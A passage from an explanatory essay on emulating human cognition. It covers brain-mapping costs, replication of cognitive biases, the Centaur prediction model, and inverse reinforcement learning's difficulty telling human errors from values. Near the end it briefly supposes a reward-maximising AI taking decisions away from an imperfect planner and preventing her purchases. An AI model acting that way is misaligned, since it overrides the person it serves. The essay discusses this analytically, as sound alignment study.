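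| Human | About a cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain | Very small regions, in patients | Test whether computers can handle the scale, using simplified cells |

Even the human sample is mostly unchecked. Researchers had fully corrected the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

The cost of mapping a brain fell from about $16,500 per nerve cell for the first worm map to about $100 for recent zebrafish projects. At $100 each, mapping a mouse's 70 million nerve cells would cost $7 billion. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that a full mouse map would take up to 17 years and cost at least $7 billion. Asimov Press now considers one possible in about five years for $100 million, which assumes that the cost per cell falls another seventyfold.

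But a map of the wiring doesn't include everything step 3 needs. Electron microscopes, which produced nearly all the existing maps, show where two cells meet but reveal little about which chemical passes between them, which receptors pick it up, or how easily the receiving cell fires. Researchers could try to infer these properties by recording the cells in a living animal, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recordings at this level of detail to remain extremely difficult in mammals for the foreseeable future. They propose finding a rule that predicts activity from structure in worms, flies and fish, then applying it to larger brains. Nobody knows yet whether one rule will carry over.

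Most current models also leave out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole groups of cells respond. These chemicals strongly affect mood and motivation, so an early human emulation that modeled them badly might copy a person's knowledge better than their drives, producing the kind of distorted mind Bostrom expects.

Lifelike behaviour can make a model look more complete than it is. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* describes a virtual fly made by Eon Systems. The company said a copy of a real fly's brain, with over 125,000 cells, was controlling the fly's simulated body. The brain model came from research published in 2024. The new part was the connection to the body, which Eon had not released. The company plans to emulate a mouse within two years.

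In September 2026, after researchers released the male fly's wiring map, people online made it appear to play video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined these demonstrations and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find didn't run all the way from sensation to movement. The fly that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had trained so heavily on one song that it couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw.

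In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill and three colleagues at the University of Washington showed how badly such a demonstration can mislead. They connected a worm's wiring to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs. In the roadmap's terms, the trained network supplied a *g* that produced the right behaviour from the wrong *f*.

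The same could happen with a human brain. If a company connected a crude copy of someone's brain to a language model that turned the copy's activity into speech, the result might talk just like the person, and psychiatrists who interviewed it would mostly be assessing the language model.

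## How well human cognition is understood

Engineers could copy a brain's flaws without understanding them, but finding and removing a flaw takes some knowledge of how people think. How much they need depends on what counts as understanding. A psychologist who studies anchoring, for example, might know that it reliably happens, and might also be able to predict how far a given number will move people's answers or explain the mental process behind the shift. Psychologists have a fairly good list of effects like anchoring, though some of the listed effects aren't real. Language models have helped psychologists make better predictions, but they can still explain much less than they can predict.

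### Which effects hold up

The Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, repeated 100 studies from three leading psychology journals for *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015). Statistically significant results appeared in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the repeats. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.403 to 0.197. The repeats reproduced about half of the results in cognitive psychology and about a quarter of those in social psychology.

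A preference for publishing significant results would make replications tend to find smaller effects than the original studies, even if every researcher were honest. Suppose the true correlation is 0.2, and small studies measure it with a standard error of 0.15. A positive estimate is significant only if it exceeds about 0.29, so every significant positive result exaggerates the effect. A careful replication will tend to find something closer to 0.2.

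*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports much the same problem across the social sciences. It covers repeats of 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About 49% of the papers replicated, but the rate ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 definitions of success. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the repeats. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so the typical effect shrank from about 6% of the variation to about 1%. Most of the repeats were large enough to detect an effect of the original size almost every time.

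Neither project was designed to test the textbook biases. The Open Science Collaboration usually repeated the last experiment in a paper, whatever its subject, so its 36% replication rate isn't the probability that anchoring is real.

Anchoring and framing effects have replicated well in direct tests. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein and colleagues retested 13 effects with over 6,000 people in 36 groups. One anchoring question told some people that Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet and others that it is lower than 45,500 feet, then asked for its height. The anchoring effects were larger than in the original research.

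The framing question described a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and another has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Most people choose the certain option, but most choose the gamble when the same programmes are described by how many people die. Klein and colleagues found a clear framing effect, though a smaller one than Kahneman and Tversky had found.

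Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, also holds up well. It combines the reference points and loss aversion described earlier with a tendency to overweight small probabilities. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), Ruggeri and colleagues gave the theory's original questions to about 4,000 people in 19 countries. They found the same main patterns, though many were weaker than in the original.

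*Social priming* has held up much worse. This is the idea that brief exposure to a word or image changes people's behaviour without their noticing. In a famous 1996 experiment, students walked more slowly down a corridor after working with words associated with old age. When Doyen and colleagues repeated it in 2012, the students slowed down only if the experimenters expected them to. In his 2011 book, Kahneman had told readers they had no choice but to believe such results. He later admitted he had put too much faith in small studies, an error he and Tversky had warned about decades earlier.

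Ego depletion, the claim that using self-control leaves people with less of it, has also largely failed to replicate. One project tested it in 23 laboratories, published in 2016, and another in 36 laboratories, published in 2021. Both found effects close to zero.

Many experiments find loss aversion, but psychologists disagree about how general it is. Gal and Rucker argued in 2018 that the evidence doesn't support a general rule that losses outweigh gains. Walasek and Stewart showed in 2015 that the result depends on the other bets people see. People looked loss-averse when the possible gains ran up to $40 and the losses only to $20, but not when the ranges were reversed. Mrkva and colleagues replied to the sceptics in 2020 with data from over 17,000 people, and found loss aversion in most of them, though its strength varied with factors such as age and knowledge. Kahneman and Tversky's figure,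 that losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains, is therefore an estimate for certain people and bets, and a machine that weighs losses differently isn't necessarily less human.

Mistakes in the catalogue of human biases could also mislead people who test language models. For years, psychologists and journalists wrote about ego depletion as an established fact. A model could learn from that writing to make characters lose self-control after a hard task, and a tester might then record this as a bias inherited from people, even though people don't have it.

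### Predicting what people will do

Centaur, the model that showed neither of the moral biases studied by Cheung and colleagues, is the most ambitious attempt to predict human choices. To make Centaur, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had seen and done so far.

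The researchers tested Centaur on participants whose data they had left out of training. They scored it with the penalty used in pretraining, averaged over people's choices, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. These scores mean that the models typically assigned probabilities of 64%, 56% and 57%, respectively, to the choice the person made. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers could compare them.

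Centaur also made good predictions when the researchers changed a familiar task, for instance by replacing spaceships with magic carpets. It did less well on logic questions, a subject they had deliberately left out of training. It gave people's answers to those questions a typical probability of 19%, compared with 15% for the original Llama.

Predicting a person's next choice well doesn't require a good model of the person. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta et al., 2025) illustrates this with two slot machines. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the rates swap halfway through the game. If a player uses the first machine for 55 rounds and then the second for 45, the rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first round. But a simulated player that followed this rule would never switch machines.

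When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play the slot-machine task by itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched. It also made many more errors than people on a card-sorting test that wasn't in its training data. The slot-machine result is less conclusive because the researchers compared Centaur with a simple learning program instead of people.

In another two-machine game, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur won about as much as people did and explored in a similar way. But matching people's winnings is an easier test than matching how they play, and Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur's choices didn't change the way people's do when more rounds remain.

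Centaur might also predict choices without using the task's instructions. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions in four tasks with an order to always answer J. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four, and they conclude that it doesn't truly understand instructions. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the text still showed participants making choices other than J, and a good predictor should have inferred that they weren't following the order. Stronger evidence is that Centaur beat the psychologists' models on two of the four tasks when it saw only the earlier choices.

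In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) looked for such shortcuts in a wider range of experiments, using smaller models trained on the same data. They kept the layout of each experiment but replaced what participants saw, and the feedback they received, with generic text. This removed about 76% of what the models had learned and made their predictions worse than guessing. The models had evidently been using what participants saw and the feedback, as well as the pattern of past choices.

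Oh and Gobet also found that model size mattered little for familiar experiments. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match the 70-billion-parameter Centaur at predicting new participants. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, larger models did clearly better, but only three of the fourteen models beat the best model that had received no psychology training. Oh and Gobet therefore recommend using such models to estimate how predictable people are in a familiar kind of experiment, and warn that nobody has validated them for anything beyond that.

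Ordinary AI assistants predict human behaviour less accurately than the pretrained models they come from. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on almost 26 million responses from about 208,000 people, and post-training made predictions worse in nearly every comparison. In the Qwen family, the gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Across model families, the gap was among the largest in reasoning experiments. Telling a model a participant's age, education and other details made almost no difference.

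Binz and colleagues suggest that pretrained models capture human shortcuts and biases, and that training for correct reasoning then overwrites them. This fits the argument that models learn human errors from human text. But the differences in how well the models predict people are small, and a model can predict people badly for reasons other than being less biased.

### Explaining how they do it

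Even a model that predicted human behaviour perfectly wouldn't explain how people think. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that a theory of cognition has to rule some behaviour out. For example, no serious theory allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones, but Centaur could learn to predict that behaviour. Bowers and colleagues (2025) object in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Centaur has none of the basic limits of a human mind. In their tests, its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

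Centaur's developers agree that it has not yet been turned into a theory, and they tried to do this for one small problem. Participants chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. The researchers had another language model, DeepSeek-R1, read the participants' choices and suggest an explanation. Its explanation was that people pick the product with more good ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert.

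This rule predicted the choices better than older theories but much worse than Centaur. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule got wrong. In these cases, people had picked a product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A new rule that combined the number of good ratings with the experts' reliability predicted choices as well as Centaur did, and a person can understand it. This is a good answer to the complaint that prediction is useless for theory, but the task was simple, and a formula that fits people's choices may not describe how they made them.

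A good explanation also tends to explain things it wasn't designed to explain. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, gives the example of a theory in which evidence builds up until it triggers a decision. Psychologists developed the theory from people's behaviour, and it later explained the activity of single brain cells.

Whole nervous systems have proved very hard to explain. In 1986, scientists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has just 302 nerve cells. They can explain some of its reflexes, such as how it backs away from a touch on the head, but not how the whole system produces its behaviour. In 2023, Randi and colleagues activated the worm's nerve cells one at a time and recorded how others responded. The wiring often predicted the responses badly, partly because the cells also release chemicals that reach cells they aren't wired to.

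More data may not be enough to understand human cognition. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the 6502, a chip from early home computers. Engineers designed the chip, so they know how it works. The study treated three games the chip could run, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

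One method imitated brain-damage studies by disabling each of the chip's roughly 3,500 transistors in turn. Disabling nearly half of them had no effect, while disabling almost as many others stopped all three games. The rest affected only one or two games. Each of these transistors does a tiny general job that some games need and others don't, but a researcher might wrongly conclude that some were "Donkey Kong transistors". Other methods found real patterns, such as the chip's clock signal, but they didn't reveal how the chip processes information.

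The experiment shows that common methods can produce neat findings and still miss how a system works. It doesn't show that brains are beyond explanation. Brains differ from microprocessors and may well be easier to study in some ways. For example, losing one nerve cell rarely stops a whole behaviour.

Psychologists have not settled on one explanation for anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay close to a number people have just considered. People may adjust away from the anchor but stop too soon, as Tversky and Kahneman proposed. Or the anchor may bring to mind facts that fit it, as Strack and Mussweiler argued later. Someone who hears that Everest is lower than 45,500 feet might think of airliners and thin air. Extra effort should help in the first case, while looking for reasons the anchor is wrong should help more in the second. Both processes may occur, depending on the question.

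Two people could show the same anchoring effect for different reasons, and so could a person and a language model. This is a reason for caution about *Shared Minds* (2026), in which Tremblay, Marois and colleagues argue that people and AI seem to think through comparable mechanisms, because both rely on statistics and approximation and share some biases.

### Whether biases are errors

The catalogue of cognitive biases lists departures from a standard, but psychologists disagree about which standard to use. Kahneman and Tversky's *heuristics and biases* research programme compares people's judgements with logic, probability theory and consistent choice. It holds that people rely on mental shortcuts, or heuristics, which usually work but cause predictable errors.

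The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer judges a mental shortcut by how well it works in the environment where people use it, a standard he calls *ecological rationality*. A shortcut that ignores information can beat a more sophisticated method when data are scarce. Suppose the sophisticated method has no bias, but its forecasts have a variance of 20 because it fits random noise in the data. A simple rule's forecasts are 3 too high on average, with a variance of 4. The average squared error is 20 for the sophisticated method and 3² + 4 = 13 for the simple rule, so the simple rule is more accurate despite its bias.

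Gigerenzer also argues that some experiments create the errors they find. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), he and Ulrich Hoffrage gave people problems that required a base rate. People reasoned correctly about 16% of the time when the numbers were percentages and 46% of the time when they were counts of people. The Pyotr puzzle also gets easier when you picture 200 guards and 60 librarians who fit the description. But even with counts, more than half the answers in the study were wrong, so the format explains only part of base-rate neglect.

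In *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), Lieder and Griffiths ask what a mind should do if thinking takes time and effort. Under their theory, anchoring can be sensible. Suppose a person's first guess is 40 points from the right answer and each adjustment halves the remaining error. Each point of error carries a penalty of 1, and the effort of each adjustment carries a penalty of 3. The first three adjustments remove 20, 10 and 5 points, so they are worth making. The fourth would remove only 2.5, so the person should stop 5 points short, which looks like a bias towards the anchor.

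A third defence, *error management*, concerns how much harm different mistakes do. Suppose a person walking through long grass sees something that might be a snake. Failing to flee from a real snake does 100 units of harm, and fleeing from a stick does 1. If the probability of a snake is *p*, staying does 100*p* units of harm on average and fleeing does 1 − *p*. Fleeing is better when 100*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, so when *p* is above 1/101, or about 1%. At 2%, a sensible person flees, even though the object is a stick 98 times out of 100.

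A machine that copied this habit of fleeing at a small chance of a snake could be badly wrong. For a delivery robot carrying urgent medicine, a snake bite might do 5 units of harm by scratching the casing, while turning back when there is no snake might do 50 by delaying the medicine. The robot should flee only if the probability of a snake is above 50/55, or about 91%. At a probability of 2%, fleeing does 49 units of harm on average and carrying on does 0.1.

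It also matters whether the machine copies the action or the belief. A person who flees may know that the shape is probably not a snake. But if people who see such shapes tend to write "That's a snake!", a language model could learn that most of them are snakes. Telling the robot how harmful each kind of mistake is would then not be enough, because it would still overestimate the chance of a snake.

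The other two defences also depend on human circumstances. With much more data, the sophisticated forecasting method might have a variance of only 2 and beat the simple rule. A computer that could make each adjustment for 0.1 should make eight, which would bring it within 0.2 of the answer. So even if psychologists were wrong to call a habit a mistake in people, it can still be a mistake in a machine.

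Arguments that an apparent bias is sensible are easy to abuse. Someone who flees at a 0.1% chance of being bitten looks too fearful if a bite is 100 times as harmful as fleeing needlessly, but sensible if it is 1,000 times as harmful. Unless researchers measure these harms separately, they can pick numbers that justify almost any behaviour.

The philosopher David Thorstad tries to avoid this when he applies the debate to machines. His *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) defends models against three accusations of bias and accepts a fourth. The three he disputes concern conditional reasoning, anchoring in code, and availability bias in identifying drug interactions from medical text.

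Such a defence can work in the drug case. If one kind of interaction is much more common than the others, a model that leans towards it when the text is unclear is using the base rate, as people are supposed to do in the Pyotr puzzle. A model that writes code resembling an example in the prompt may also be right, because programmers often include an example when they want something like it. Either habit becomes an error if the text clearly describes a different interaction or the request clearly calls for different code.

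The bias Thorstad accepts in language models is framing. In 2023, Talboy and Fuller found that the models changed their choice in the disease problem when the wording changed, as people do. Thorstad considers this a real flaw because both versions describe the same programmes. Some psychologists would still defend the change in choice. David Mandel argued in 2014 that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the two versions different. Others have disputed his results, and the defence wouldn't apply to a question that says "exactly 200".

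### What each route requires

For biases that come from text, testers mostly need a reliable catalogue of those biases and a suitable standard. Better predictions of human answers would help them tell inherited biases from others. For example, a model like Centaur could estimate how people would answer the 30 management questions Kraishan gave to language models, but its estimates would be only a rough guide if those questions were unlike the experiments it was trained on.

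To correct a bias that comes from ratings, developers need to predict how it affects those ratings. For example, to offset raters' taste for flattery, they need to know how much extra reward flattering answers get. Knowing why raters like flattery would help developers predict whether the same correction will work with different raters or on different subjects.

A catalogue is less useful for drives such as fear, because a developer also needs to know what the drive does for people and what consequences it is suited to, as the snake example shows. Even then, the developer might not be able to tell whether a person who flees is overestimating the danger or cares a great deal about avoiding it. Working out people's goals from their behavior is a separate problem.

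To emulate a brain, engineers would need to understand only its individual cells. To remove a bias from the emulation, they would also need to know how millions of cells together produce that bias. Scientists can't yet explain most of the behavior of the worm C. elegans, which has only 302 neurons. To build an AI that learns the way a brain does, engineers would need to understand how the cortex learns and, if the AI is to be kind, how human social instincts work.

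## Telling human errors from human values

A man who fears snakes may behave the same way whether he has the odds of a bite wrong or knows the odds and still dreads one. An assistant that plans his walks should correct him in the first case and keep him out of the long grass in the second.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to work out what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward and the program learns how to act, whereas here the program observes the actions and tries to infer the reward. Economists similarly deduce people's preferences from what they buy.

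Researchers often write the problem as π = *p*(*R*). *R* is the reward, a number for how much the person wants each action in each situation. π is the *policy*, a list of what the person would do in every situation. *p* is the *planner*, which turns the person's wants into actions and so contains all their foresight, forgetfulness and bias. The observer sees π and must assume something about *p* to find *R*.

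Most programs assume people choose well apart from random slips. The usual formula is the one that reward models use for raters, extended to any number of options. It makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(β × value), where the value is the total reward that should follow and β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. Biases don't cancel out over many observations the way random slips do.

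### The doughnut shop

Marta passes a doughnut shop on her way home. Eating a doughnut gives her 10 points of pleasure at once and takes away 15 points of health one step later. She divides the value of anything *t* steps away by 1 + *t*, a pattern called *hyperbolic discounting*. At the shop, the doughnut is worth 10 − 15/2 = 2.5 to her, so she eats it. Two steps earlier, it was worth 10/3 − 15/4, or about −0.4, so she planned to walk past.

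Felix doesn't discount, and a doughnut does only 8 points of harm to his health. Its net value to him is 10 − 8 = 2 at any distance, so he plans to buy one and does. His purchases and Marta's look identical, but a good assistant might send Marta home by another street and leave Felix alone.

Marta's earlier plan does distinguish them, but only for an observer whose model allows people to change their minds just because a reward is closer. Many programs use *exponential discounting* instead, which multiplies value by a fixed fraction γ for each step of delay. The doughnut is then worth 10 − 15γ at the shop and γ²(10 − 15γ) two steps earlier. These numbers always have the same sign, so the model never predicts a change of mind. An observer who uses it has to treat either the plan or the purchase as a random slip. If Marta buys a doughnut every day, the observer will probably conclude that she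 thinks the doughnuts are worth it.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that allows for changes of mind when inferring preferences. It compared many possible people with different preferences, beliefs, discounting and randomness, and calculated which best explained a character's walks among a few restaurants. Some of these possible people didn't foresee temptation, while others did and took a longer route to avoid it.

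In one test, the character ate at a doughnut shop on two walks and took a detour to a vegetarian café on a third. A model that did not account for temptation inferred that the character preferred doughnuts. The new program gave a 59% probability that the character preferred the café, since the detour could be a way to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54% also thought the character preferred the café.

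That is barely more than half, and agreement with human judges is a limited test because the character was invented and the judges could share a mistake. When Evans and colleagues didn't tell people what the character knew, people more often explained a visit to the doughnut shop by a simple preference or a false belief (perhaps the character didn't know about a nearer branch) than by temptation. An observer therefore has to work out people's beliefs as well as their wants and biases.

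### Explanations that fit any behaviour

What if the observer assumes nothing about the planner? Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that any reward then fits any behaviour. Even if the observer knows everything Marta would ever do, these explanations all fit:

| What her planner does | What she wants | What an assistant would conclude |
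|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | Exactly what she does at each moment | She never makes a mistake |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | Anything except what she does | Everything she does is a mistake |
| Ignores rewards | Nothing | Nothing matters to her |

Each explanation predicts all her actions perfectly, so watching her longer can't rule any of them out. Whatever an AI does on her behalf could fall short of the best outcome by at least half as much as the worst possible choice would.

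Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program that produces Marta's policy is 1,000,000 bits long. No explanation that fits can be much shorter, because running its planner on its reward produces that policy. Each explanation in the table adds only a short instruction to that program, such as "reward whatever the policy does". If the instruction takes 200 bits, the whole explanation takes 1,000,200 bits, which is close to the minimum.

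A sensible account of Marta would also have to include how steeply she discounts the future, and perhaps why an irrelevant number affects what she'll pay for chocolate more than what she'll pay for wine. We can't even use simplicity to distinguish what she wants from its exact opposite, because reversing both the true planner and the true reward gives the same behaviour and adds little more than two minus signs to the program.

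This result assumes that the observer has only behaviour as evidence and that the planner can be any function, however unlike a human brain. It also depends on the programming language, because someone could invent one in which the true account of Marta is written as a single 0. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, but computer scientists have no agreed definition of one.

They also don't prove that a sensible account is more complex than the ones in the table. Their argument is that judging someone irrational takes information that isn't in the person's behaviour. Such judgements vary between cultures, between people in the same culture, and sometimes within one person from moment to moment.

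### What more data can't add

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that even unlimited data would not solve the problem of telling a person's errors from their values. He imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible series of observations. He thought nobody knew how to get from such a table to even a reasonable approximation of what the person wants.

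Better prediction doesn't solve this, because a perfect predictor of human behaviour reproduces the mistakes too. An AI meant to make better decisions than people also needs an error model, a separate account of which human behaviour to leave out. Christiano calls the error model "the main affair." A perfect version of Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, would predict both Marta's plan and her purchase, but it wouldn't show which of them an assistant should help her with.

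Christiano accepts that a simple model of errors can work for a narrow task like driving from one place to another, but he doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company. He also isn't sure that cognitive science will provide a better model. Enough progress might show how to separate errors from values, but he thinks it more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined.

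Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which knowing how someone thinks would help show what she wants. A poker player with a very strong hand must call her opponent's bet or fold. Only a rare pair of cards would beat her, but he is playing as if he has it. She calls. She may want the money and expect to win because the odds favor her, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. The two explanations imply exactly opposite rewards. Anyone who could inspect her reasoning would see whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from his manner, and could infer what she wanted.

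So a better understanding of cognition could provide evidence that isn't available from behaviour alone. But the inspector would first have to know which activity in her brain represented the cards and which represented her opponent's confidence. The worm research described earlier suggests that such knowledge is still far off.

### Learning the bias from behaviour

If observers can't avoid assumptions, they could make weak ones and learn the rest from data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. That still allows the reversed explanation, so they also assumed either that the observer already knew what the person wanted in some situations or that the person was close to rational.

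They tested the idea on simulated people walking around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Some walkers planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, discounted the future as Marta does, or misjudged the risk of slipping onto the wrong square. Each type also came in a version that sometimes chose at random. A neural network learned how the walkers planned, and the researchers used it to infer the rewards from the walkers' moves. They then calculated how much reward a perfect planner would collect if it relied on the inferred rewards, and scored the result as a share of the greatest possible reward.

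| What the observer assumed | Average score |
|---|---|
| People are perfectly rational | 67% |
| People are rational apart from random slips | 80% |
| People plan consistently, and some of their rewards are known | 90% |
| People plan consistently and are close to rational | 86% |
| People plan consistently | 3% |

The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. With nothing tying the planner to rationality, the program learned almost nothing about the walkers' goals, yet it was the best version at predicting their moves. When the researchers moved the walls of the grid, it predicted 72% of the perfectly rational walkers' moves, compared with 62% and 64% for the two versions with a further assumption. This fits Christiano's argument that predicting what people will do is different from knowing what they want.

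Shah and colleagues were fairly pessimistic about their method, because the neural network planned imprecisely. An exact planning program that assumed rationality scored 98% on perfectly rational walkers, compared with 87% for the network that knew some rewards. It also beat the network on every biased walker who made no random choices. But it scored only 9% on walkers who were rational apart from random slips, and it averaged 72% over all the walkers. Their conclusion that imprecise planning outweighs the benefit of learning biases therefore holds only for walkers who rarely slip. It is also unclear how well any of these methods would work on real people, whose true rewards nobody can look up.

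### The cost of a wrong model

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated belief in their control over chance events. They found that treating these people as rational apart from random mistakes could be worse than ignoring their behaviour.

Watching someone can be worse than not watching. Suppose Marta cares more about her health than about the doughnut, but an observer starts with even odds on which matters more to her. The observer assumes that she is three times as likely to buy a doughnut if she cares more about the doughnut. After five purchases, the observer's odds are 243 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. More data makes the observer more confident without improving the observer's model of how Marta chooses.

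The observer's model doesn't have to be perfect, however. In many of the simulations, Chan and colleagues got much better results by assuming the right type of bias, even when they got its strength wrong.

With a correct model of the bias, an observer can learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. If a doughnut costs Marta *L* points of health, her purchase shows that 10 − *L*/2 is positive, so *L* is below 20. Her earlier plan not to buy it shows that 10/3 − *L*/4 is negative, so *L* is above 13.3. Felix's plan and purchase show only that his cost is below 10. But an observer who wrongly assumed that Marta doesn't discount would conclude from her purchase that her cost is below 10, when it is 15.

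Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences. Drivers who planned well ahead merged between two cars in the same way whatever they preferred, so a program inferring preferences from their driving gave the true ones a typical probability of 25%, no better than guessing. Short-sighted drivers who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake. When the program used data from short-sighted drivers, the typical probability rose to 50%.

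Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out mathematically how wrong the usual assumptions can be before they mislead an observer with unlimited data. An observer who assumes perfect rationality can be misled by any departure from it. An observer who assumes that people make random mistakes can still find the best policy if the person takes the best action more often than any other. Marta always buys the doughnut, so she fails this condition if walking past is the best action. Under all of the standard models, a wrong discount rate can lead the observer to the wrong policy. However, this result counts any error in the inferred policy as a failure, and a nearly correct rate might give a nearly correct policy.

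*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces that pass-or-fail test with a measure of how far the inferred reward is from the true one. It concludes that very mild errors in the model of the person can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. These are worst cases, and a typical error may be much smaller.

The latest of these papers, *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), deals with people who discount as Marta does. In one example, someone is deciding whether to join a gym. Before discounting, joining is worth −1 point, exercising one step later is worth −16, and the benefit a step after that is worth 30. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person joins. Once they have joined, exercising is worth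 −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they don't exercise. It isn't obvious which choice an assistant should count as best for them.

If a person discounts exponentially and otherwise makes only random slips, an observer with the right model and unlimited data can learn enough to rank every possible policy. Skalse and Abate show that with other kinds of discounting, the person's behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the best policy, even if the observer has the right model.

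This result and the finding that biased behaviour can be more informative rest on different assumptions about what the observer already knows. The observers in Chan and colleagues' simulations chose between at most 64 possible rewards, while Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward. Already knowing roughly what people want makes it much easier to infer their values from their behaviour.

### Whether modest assumptions are enough

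Armstrong and Mindermann don't think their result makes the problem hopeless. People constantly judge each other's mistakes and often agree, so they must share some assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong. Developers could try to give an AI the same assumptions. Shah and colleagues' simulation suggests that even limited assumptions can help a lot, since assuming that people are close to rational raised the average score from 3% to 86%.

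Language models may already have learned many of these assumptions, because people often write about things they regret and call them mistakes. A model trained on thousands of accounts of broken diets can probably predict that most readers would call Marta's purchase a lapse. But psychologists discovered many cognitive biases only recently, so a model trained on writing from 1950 would have had little reason to count anchoring as an error. An AI that learns from people which of their actions are mistakes can therefore overlook the same mistakes they do, even if it reasons perfectly from what it has learned.

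Modest assumptions also leave hard cases open. If every moment counts equally, a doughnut leaves Marta 5 points worse off, which supports her plan to walk past. But counting every moment equally is a judgement about what is good for her, and any standard for deciding whether a bias is an error involves the same kind of judgement. Most people would side with the plan if she were trying to stop smoking, but fewer would if she planned every Friday to work all weekend and then went hiking with friends.

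An assistant could instead ask Marta what she wants. Christiano includes clarifying questions in the approach he discusses, and they should help a lot in ordinary cases. If Marta says she is trying to eat fewer doughnuts, and she is honest and knows what she wants, every explanation in Armstrong and Mindermann's table is wrong.

But her answer is also behaviour, and an observer needs assumptions to interpret it. She might give one answer at lunch and another at the counter. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which question order changed how people assessed their own values. In another experiment, some people changed their minds about which option was rational after hearing an argument for one of the options. Asking her on several occasions would at least reveal such conflicts, so the assistant could avoid acting on a guess.

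A commenter on Christiano's essay suggests that when a preference is unclear, an AI should protect the person's ability to choose, even if this satisfies fewer preferences. Developers would have to build in this protection. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an AI that only maximises the reward it has inferred can get more of that reward by taking decisions away from someone who plans imperfectly. If such an AI classed Marta's purchases as mistakes, it would have a reason to prevent them.

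*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) questions whether preferences are the right target for alignment. An accountant can serve a client well by following instructions and professional standards, without a theory of what the client ultimately wants. An assistant with similar standards could give Marta the route she asks for, and mention the street without a doughnut shop if she has asked for help with her diet.

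This avoids the impossibility result, because nobody has to infer a reward from her behaviour. But someone has to write the standards, and a rule about when to warn a customer about sugar or debt already contains a judgement about which choices are mistakes. If the people writing the rule share a bias, they can include it in that judgement.

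## Whether building first is a hazard

People already run banks, hospitals and armies with all the biases psychologists have catalogued, so a machine that only repeated those biases might make nothing worse. To conclude that building such a machine now is dangerous, we need a reason why a fault matters more in a machine than in a person, and the reason usually given is scale.

### One error in every copy

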